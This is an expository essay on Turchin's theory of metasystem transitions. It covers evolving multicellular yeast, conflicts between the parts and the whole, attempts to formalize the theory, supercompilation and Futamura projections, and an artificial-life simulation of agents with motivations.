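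The team set up 15 populations of yeast. Five couldn't use oxygen, five depended on it, and five could use it but also had sugar to live on. Every day the clusters grew and then sank through liquid, and the researchers moved the fastest sinkers, which tend to be the largest, to fresh food. They repeated this 600 times, or about 3,000 generations.

In all five populations that couldn't use oxygen, the clusters became visible to the naked eye. Their average radius rose from 16 to 434 micrometers, which is about a 20,000-fold increase in volume, and the number of cells per cluster rose from around 100 to about 450,000. The other ten populations remained microscopic.

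This growth did not need a controller in any ordinary sense. The cells became longer, which at first reduced crowding and strain inside the cluster. Later the branches wrapped around one another, so one broken link no longer split the cluster. The evolved clusters were as tough as wood, while their ancestors had been weaker than gelatin. Cells at the center had the same size and shape as cells at the edge, so there was no sign of a separate controlling part. The clusters formed in the first place because of a loss of regulation. *Constraints on the G1/S transition pathway may favor selection of multicellularity* explains that *ACE2* normally switches on genes for enzymes that help mother and daughter cells separate.

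Calling the entangled branches a controller would reduce the word to "what keeps the parts together." If the clusters haven't yet gone through a metasystem transition, their parts multiplied before a controller formed, which the law rules out. The best defense of the law is that the experimenters supplied the control by choosing which clusters survived. That is true, but it shows that something other than a controller inside the organism can make extra parts useful. *Oxygen suppression of macroscopic multicellularity* cautions that the sinking test doesn't imitate any particular natural condition, but adds that predators, among other things, may favor larger groups in nature.

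The experiment fits a weaker form of the law, in which the invention that precedes the greatest growth in numbers need not be a controller. The largest clusters became possible only after a structural invention, the entanglement of branches.

The experiment also complicates Turchin's point about volume and surface. The early clusters broke from internal strain caused by their own growth, and a larger volume made the strain worse. Larger clusters are also harder to feed, because food enters through the surface and, beyond a certain size, diffusion alone can't supply all the cells. *Metabolically driven flows enable exponential growth in macroscopic multicellular yeast* reports that flows driven by the yeast's own metabolism overcome this limit. Here too, the cells needed a way to move nutrients, but not a controller.

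### Parts that compete with the whole

Biologists usually study such changes as "major transitions," a term that John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry made famous in a 1995 book. *Geometry Shapes Evolution of Early Multicellularity* (Libby, Ratcliff and colleagues, 2014) describes a major transition as one in which formerly autonomous entities become parts of a new, higher-level entity. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry emphasized that units that could reproduce independently before the transition can afterward do so only as part of the whole.

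Their list overlaps with Turchin's theory where cells form animals and where people form societies with language. But reflexes and learning, which are central to Turchin's series, are not major transitions in this sense, because a dog that learns still reproduces as one animal. The test of reproduction is also practical, since a biologist can often check whether a part still reproduces alone without first deciding what controls it.

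The emphasis on reproduction raises the question of why the parts don't put their own reproduction first, which Turchin hardly discussed in 1977. In his first chapter he noted that selection can act on individual living things and, when these become parts of something larger, on the structure of the whole as well. He didn't ask what happens when selection at the two levels conflicts. His law assumes that subsystems multiply because this is useful *to the organism*.

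Heylighen and Campbell (1995), in *Selection of Organization at the Social Level*, noted that starting from similar units, as Turchin does, makes the conflict worse, because similar units need the same resources. Trees in a forest, for example, grow taller to escape one another's shade. They all use resources to grow longer trunks, but on average they get no more light. In a cooperating group, a member that takes the benefits without contributing does better than the rest, so its descendants spread. Selection among individuals also tends to work faster than selection among groups, because a group has vastly more possible arrangements to try. The combinatorial explosion that Turchin used to explain hierarchies therefore also makes it harder for them to form.

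Heylighen and Campbell's solution is a "shared control," such as the same genes in every member. If the members can't diverge genetically, what is good for one copy of the genes is good for all. Snowflake yeast comes close to this because of its shape. *Origins of multicellular evolvability in snowflake yeast* explains that each new cluster descends from a single cell, so its members are usually clones and need no special defenses against cheats. Copying makes units compete for the same resources, but it can also give them the same genetic interests.

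When groups are not closed, single cells can free-ride on them, as another yeast species shows. *Synergistic cooperation promotes multicellular performance and unicellular free-rider persistence* reports that ten populations of the dairy yeast *Kluyveromyces lactis* all evolved clusters by the tenth daily round of selection for fast sinking, but single cells persisted among them. According to *Population density constrains coexistence of cooperative and cheating Kluyveromyces lactis*, one single-celled strain attaches to clusters and sinks with them, while growing faster than they do.

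Specialization gives Turchin part of an answer. A muscle cell that has lost the ability to live alone has less to gain by leaving the animal. But specialization can't explain how cells began to cooperate, because it comes later. It is also rare. Heylighen and Campbell cite the biologist Leo Buss's count of 23 groups of single-celled organisms and their relatives. Seventeen include multicellular forms, but only three, the plants, fungi and animals, developed specialized cells in more than a handful of species. Even in animals, cells compete despite having identical genes. Further controls limit this competition through signals between neighboring cells, without a central coordinator.

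Sharov stated the missing condition, that a metasystem transition succeeds only if cooperation between the components is evolutionarily stable. In ants, that stability came before the parts diversified, much as Turchin would have expected. Heylighen and Campbell describe workers that keep one another from breeding by spreading the queen's fertility-suppressing scent and by eating eggs that other workers lay. Selection on whole colonies could produce the elaborate castes of workers and soldiers only after worker sterility had become dependable.

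## How was the idea formalized?

Turchin's formulas for evolution name activities, but nobody can calculate with them. He tried to make the idea more exact through what he called *progressive formalization*. The method starts from words people understand intuitively, uses them to define further concepts, and then returns to define the first words more exactly. For example, physicists began by measuring bodies with rulers and found out much later that a ruler is a structure of atoms. The later concept of a ruler depends on the earlier one and doesn't replace it.

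Turchin considered a language formal if its use depends only on the form of its expressions, not on their intuitive meaning, so that a suitably built machine could use it. His work on computer programs meets this standard, but his general definition of a metasystem transition does not.

### The general definition

In the *Dialogue*, Turchin built the definition from action. An agent is an organized set of actions, and it has freedom when it can choose among several of them. Causation occurs when one agent's action restricts another's freedom. When the skeptic objects that letting someone out of jail increases freedom, Turchin replies that it does so by restricting the locks and the jailers.

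These concepts let Turchin put symbols on the control loop. A controller, C′, normally contains an agent, A′, and a representation, R′, of the controlled system, S. Each restricts the next in the loop A′ → S → R′ → A′. In the sea animal, A′ is the cell that moves the shell and R′ is the firing of the temperature classifier. Turchin then wrote the transition as

**S → S′ = C′ * (S1 + S2 + … + Sn)**

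S is the original system, and S1 to Sn are *n* systems of the same type. The plus signs join them, the star means "controls," and S′ is the resulting metasystem. The first arrow stands for the transition, which Turchin regarded as a physical process that creates a new agent.

The formula is only shorthand, because Turchin gave no rules for calculating with the star or the plus. For instance, it doesn't show whether controlling two systems together is the same as controlling each one separately. Vladimir Redko, who also used the theory in simulations, writes the definition as S′ = C + ΣSi, where ΣSi is the sum of the lower systems. Using a plus instead of Turchin's star changes no results.

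### A hydrogen molecule as a control loop

Turchin did give equations for one case, the hydrogen molecule, where he saw the electron shell as the controller of the two protons. He treated the molecule classically and in one dimension, with three equations:

- dx/dt = p/m. The distance between the atoms, x, changes at a rate equal to the moving proton's momentum, p, divided by its mass, m. This is the link from the controlled system to the representation, which is x.
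- F = −k(x − x0). The force, F, pulls x back toward its equilibrium value, x0, and the constant k measures how stiff the bond is. This is the link from the representation to the controlling agent.
- dp/dt = F. The force changes the proton's momentum, which closes the loop.

Suppose that the atoms are at distance x0 and something knocks one proton outward with momentum p0. The distance grows, so F becomes negative, slows the proton, stops it and pulls it back. The proton passes the equilibrium point, F changes sign, and the motion repeats. Solving the equations gives

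x = x0 + (p0/√(km)) sin(√(k/m) t)

where t is time. This is an oscillation that never dies out. A weight on a frictionless spring obeys the same equations, so on Turchin's reading the spring controls the weight.

The electron shell is probably not a separate controller. The equations have no symbol for it. The constants k and x0 summarize the combined effect of the electrons and protons, including the repulsion between the protons, and the shell's shape depends on where the protons are. The representation is not separate from what it represents, either. The distance between the two protons represents itself, so it can't be inaccurate, whereas in the sea animal a cell's firing represents the water temperature and could be inaccurate if the cell were damaged.

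Turchin recognized part of this difficulty. He said the link from representation to action in the molecule follows directly from a law of nature and is not "semantic". In a semantic relation, an agent interprets some object as a code, and a different code could often have led to the same action. One example is a cell making proteins from its DNA.

If the definition required a semantic link, it would exclude molecules and crystals and capture something distinctive about life. Joslyn moved in this direction in a 1995 paper on control, which the Principia Cybernetica Project's *The Quantum of Evolution* describes as emphasizing "the essential role of semantics." Principia Cybernetica Web's *Supersystem* similarly distinguishes a supersystem, which contains another system as a part, from a metasystem, which is *about* another system, for example because it represents it. By this definition, a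 hydrogen molecule is only a supersystem of two atoms.

Turchin preferred the broad definition because he wanted metasystem transitions to be a fundamental feature of the world, including basic physics. His limiting case was cosmic rays, which "control" genes by causing mutations, without any representation. A definition this broad can't separate living things from crystals, so any account of what is special about life has to come from another part of the theory.

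### Restrictions that vary

Heylighen offered a different general definition in 1995, based on *variety*, the range of states something could be in. A system is a constraint on variety. Three lamps that can each be on or off have eight combinations, but an ordinary traffic light uses only three of them, and this restriction makes the lamps a system.

Heylighen defined a metasystem as "constrained variations of constrained variety." Suppose a control center can switch the traffic light between a daytime and a nighttime program. Switching programs varies the restriction on the lamps. If those are the only two programs available, the variation is itself restricted, so the light and the center form a metasystem. Heylighen classified higher-order systems by whether they have constraint, static variety and dynamic variation, which gives eight combinations. Two of the resulting classes are metasystems,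 which he distinguished from supersystems.

In Heylighen's account, the feedback behind the law of branching growth runs between variety and constraint. He therefore regarded metasystem transitions as phases of faster change in a continuous process rather than sudden jumps. His list of transitions starts before life, with mechanical motion and self-organizing physical structures, so he didn't limit the concept to living things. In their introduction to the 1995 papers, he and Joslyn acknowledged that Heylighen's definition differed in some respects from Turchin's and that there was still no consensus on many basic questions.

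### Programs that work on programs

In computing, the objects and operations are exact. A program F turns an input x into a result, F(x). A programmer can also write F down as a piece of data, code(F), and give it to an interpreter, Int, a program that reads code and carries it out:

**Int(code(F), x) = F(x)**

For Turchin the step from F to Int was a metasystem transition. F works on x, and Int works on a representation of F.

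A tiny language might have two commands, D for "double the number" and I for "increase it by one." Given the code DI and the number 5, the interpreter Int reads D and gets 10, then reads I and gets 11. If the code is fixed but the number x is unknown, a *specializer*, Spec, can carry out in advance every step of Int that doesn't depend on x. It reads D and records 2x, then reads I and records 2x + 1. Specializing Int in this way compiles the code into the program T(x) = 2x + 1, which gives the same results as Int running DI but doesn't have to read any commands.

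Since Spec is also a program, it can be applied to itself. (Strictly, a program given to another program as data is always in coded form.)

1. Spec(Int, code(F)) = T, a compiled version of F.
2. Spec(Spec, Int) = Comp, a compiler. Given code(F), it produces T without going through the interpreter again.
3. Spec(Spec, Spec) produces a program that turns any interpreter into a compiler.

Computer scientists call these the Futamura projections, after Yoshihiko Futamura. According to *Programs as Diagrams* (2022), Futamura reached them independently of Turchin but much later. That order seems wrong, since *Towards application of supercompilation and metacomputation to high performance computing* (Klimov, 2012) dates Futamura's original paper to 1971 and Turchin's first paper on the subject to 1972.

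In *A Roadmap to Metacomputation by Supercompilation*, Glück and Sørensen turned the pattern into a three-step definition of a metasystem transition. The first step takes a particular computation, such as running DI on 5. The second replaces some of its data with a placeholder, which gives a family of computations, here DI on any x. The third encodes that family as data and applies another program to it. The result is again an ordinary computation, so the steps can be repeated, for instance with a placeholder for DI.

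This definition meets Turchin's standard because a machine can follow it. It is much narrower than his theory of evolution, since it leaves out replication, selection and feedback. Glück and Sørensen point out that it also leaves the goal of the transition open. The levels behave differently as well, since an animal's old control loops keep working beneath the new ones, while the compiled program T no longer contains its interpreter.

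### Two passes or one

Turchin's own specializer was the supercompiler. It follows a program whose input is partly unknown and branches wherever the next step depends on the missing information. This process, called *driving*, can produce an infinite tree of possible computations. To get a finite program, the supercompiler loops back when a situation repeats an earlier one. If the two situations are only similar, the supercompiler can replace the parts that differ with a variable, a step called *generalization*.

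Turchin (1993), in *Program transformation with metasystem transitions*, used a small example. One function, f, turns every *a* in a string into *b*, and another, g, turns every *b* into *c*. To compute g(f(x)), the original program goes through the string twice. The supercompiler drives it with x unknown:

- If x is empty, the result is empty.
- If x is an *a* followed by a remainder, x′, then f produces a *b* followed by f(x′). Now g can turn that *b* into a *c*, which leaves *c* followed by g(f(x′)).
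- g(f(x′)) has the same form as the starting expression, so the supercompiler loops back.

The new program replaces each *a* with *c* directly, in one pass.

The method fails if f keeps its results in a separate store and returns them only at the end, because g then has no input until f has finished. The supercompiler detects that the store is growing, replaces its contents with a variable and produces a program with the same two loops.

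Turchin solved this by putting an interpreter between the supercompiler and the function. He wrote the arrangement as Scp > Int > F > D, where Scp is the supercompiler, Int the interpreter, F the function and D the data, and ">" means that the system on the left examines, controls and manipulates the one on the right. The interpreter receives a compact description of all the possible histories of the computation instead of ordinary code. In this case, the description is any number of steps by f followed by any number of steps by g. Only histories with equal numbers of both can occur, since *aaa* needs three steps of each. The interpreter can examine a history from either end or unroll both loops together, so the supercompiler can match the first step of f with the first step of g.

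Turchin needed three rounds to reach the one-pass program. The first merged the loops but left two unnecessary counters and some branches that could never finish successfully. The second removed these but introduced a new counter, which made the program check repeatedly whether it was done. These checks took time proportional to *n*² for a string of length *n*. The third produced the one-pass program, which takes time proportional to *n*. Repeating ordinary supercompilation would have achieved nothing after the first attempt.

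The same arrangement can run a function backward. The interpreter searches for histories that end in a given output and recovers the input from them. For f, Turchin derived a program that removes one *b* at a time from the output and adds an *a* to the answer. Glück and Sørensen report that one of the earliest results of this kind was subtraction, obtained by inverting a program for binary addition.

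This paper finally gives rules for the plus sign. If G1 and G2 are sets of histories, then Int(G1 + G2) = Int(G1) + Int(G2). Turchin used this rule repeatedly in his derivations, which he did by hand because his supercompiler was not yet connected to an interpreter. The interpreter was a "clever" one that could search histories in several ways, so he left open whether putting a second interpreter above it would improve anything. The example shows that a well-designed new level can help, but not that adding levels is useful in itself.

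### From self-application to practical use

Supercompilers are harder to apply to themselves than simpler specializers because their logic is more intricate. In 1996 Turchin and two colleagues presented what they called the first self-applicable model of a supercompiler, along with some tests. They restricted its input to "flat" Refal, which doesn't allow nested function calls. They also let it jump between levels, so that it could compute directly wherever possible instead of interpreting every step. Their work gave a runnable form to one of Turchin's central ideas, a system that becomes its own object.

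Practical use has lagged far behind. *Finite Countermodel Based Verification for Program Transformation (A Case Study)* (2015) names SCP4 as the most advanced supercompiler for Refal. Klimov and colleagues built one for the widely used language Java between 1999 and 2003. In one demonstration it took an interpreter for formulas and a formula for square roots, and produced a plain loop that repeatedly replaces x with 0.5(x + a/x). The interpreter had disappeared, as in the example with DI. In 2012 Klimov still described the technique as "not in practice yet." It needed human guidance, and both the size of the new program and the time needed to create it could grow exponentially.

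According to *The Long Way to Deforestation (Technical Report)* (2024), supercompilation still takes a great deal of computation, partly because the supercompiler must keep comparing new situations with large sets of earlier ones, and few implementations are available. Its speedups are also at most linear, so it can make a program several times faster but can't change how the running time grows with the input. This limit applies to direct supercompilation. Turchin's third round did better, although the slow program it improved came from his second round.

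*The Next 700 Program Transformers* (2021) presents a hierarchy of program transformers in which each level builds on those below it. Level 1 is a form of supercompilation, and the paper credits Turchin with the first attempt to go beyond it, using his grammars of computation histories. The hierarchy avoids repeatedly encoding programs as data, which the paper treats as a difficulty of metasystem transitions. Transformers can therefore become more powerful without the kind of step that Turchin thought essential.

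### Euclid, Hilbert and Gödel

Turchin found the same hierarchy in mathematics. On the first level, Euclid proves theorems about numbers and figures. On the second, David Hilbert treats proofs themselves as objects, expressing them in formal logic and checking them by fixed rules. On the third, Kurt Gödel proves results about such a formal system, including that some of its statements can be neither proved nor refuted.

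This example fits better than the hydrogen molecule because the representation is separate from what it represents. A formula stands for a step in an argument, much as code(F) stands for F, and Gödel went further by encoding formulas as numbers. Control is clear on Hilbert's level, where the rules determine which proofs are acceptable. It is weaker on Gödel's level because his theorem describes the limits of formal systems and doesn't direct anyone's proofs.

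Supercompilers can do some work of this kind. Glück and Sørensen gave a supercompiler a program that tests whether *n* + 0 equals *n*, with *n* unknown. It produced a program that returns "true" for every *n*, which proves the theorem. Mathematicians would normally prove it by induction.

### Simulated grazers

For biology, the closest equivalent to a machine test is a simulation in which a new level of control might evolve. In *Alife Model of Evolutionary Emergence of Purposeful Adaptive Behavior*, Burtsev, Red'ko and Gusarev placed 200 agents in a row of 900 cells where patches of grass appeared at random. Each agent could see only its own cell and the two next to it. At each step it could rest, move, jump, eat or mate, and it died if its energy ran out.

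A neural network with nine inputs and seven outputs chose the action. Its 9 × 7 = 63 connection strengths were the agent's genes, which offspring inherited from two parents with small mutations. Seven inputs described the surroundings. The other two were "motivations" that depended on the agent's energy, R:

- The motivation to find food was (R0 − R)/R0, or zero if R exceeded R0.
- The motivation to mate was R/R1, up to a maximum of 1.

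R0 was the ideal amount of energy and R1 was half of R0. An agent with a tenth of the ideal amount therefore had a food motivation of 0.9 and a mating motivation of 0.2. At nine tenths, the values were 0.1 and 1. Having a child used up as much of the parents' energy as five portions of grass supplied, so mating when hungry was dangerous.

The researchers compared populations that had working motivation inputs with populations in which they had switched these inputs off:

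| Chance of grass appearing in a cell at each step | With motivations | Without motivations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 | died out | died out |
| 1 in 200 | survived | died out |
| 1 in 20 | survived, larger population | survived, smaller population |

Agents without motivations ended up with three simple reflexes: eat grass if there is any, mate with a neighbor if there is one, and otherwise rest. The designers had supplied the first two, and evolution added the third. Agents with motivations used the same three rules but suppressed mating when their energy was low. Burtsev and colleagues described this as a new level of hierarchy and compared it to Turchin's step from simple reflexes to the complex reflex.

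The behavior fits that description because an internal state now controls which reflex operates. But the designers supplied the two motivation inputs and the formulas behind them, so mutation only had to adjust the strengths of the connections from these inputs, which started at zero. The motivations also fed into the same single layer of neurons as the sight of grass, so the second level is an interpretation of the agents' behavior, not a separate part of the network.

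The comparison is also weak because only the agents with motivations received information about their own energy, which could explain their success without any hierarchy. A fairer test would give both populations this information and let only one of them evolve a separate unit that switches the reflexes on and off. To test the law of branching growth as well, the simulation would also have to let the number of reflexes evolve. In this one, the network had the same 63 connections throughout.
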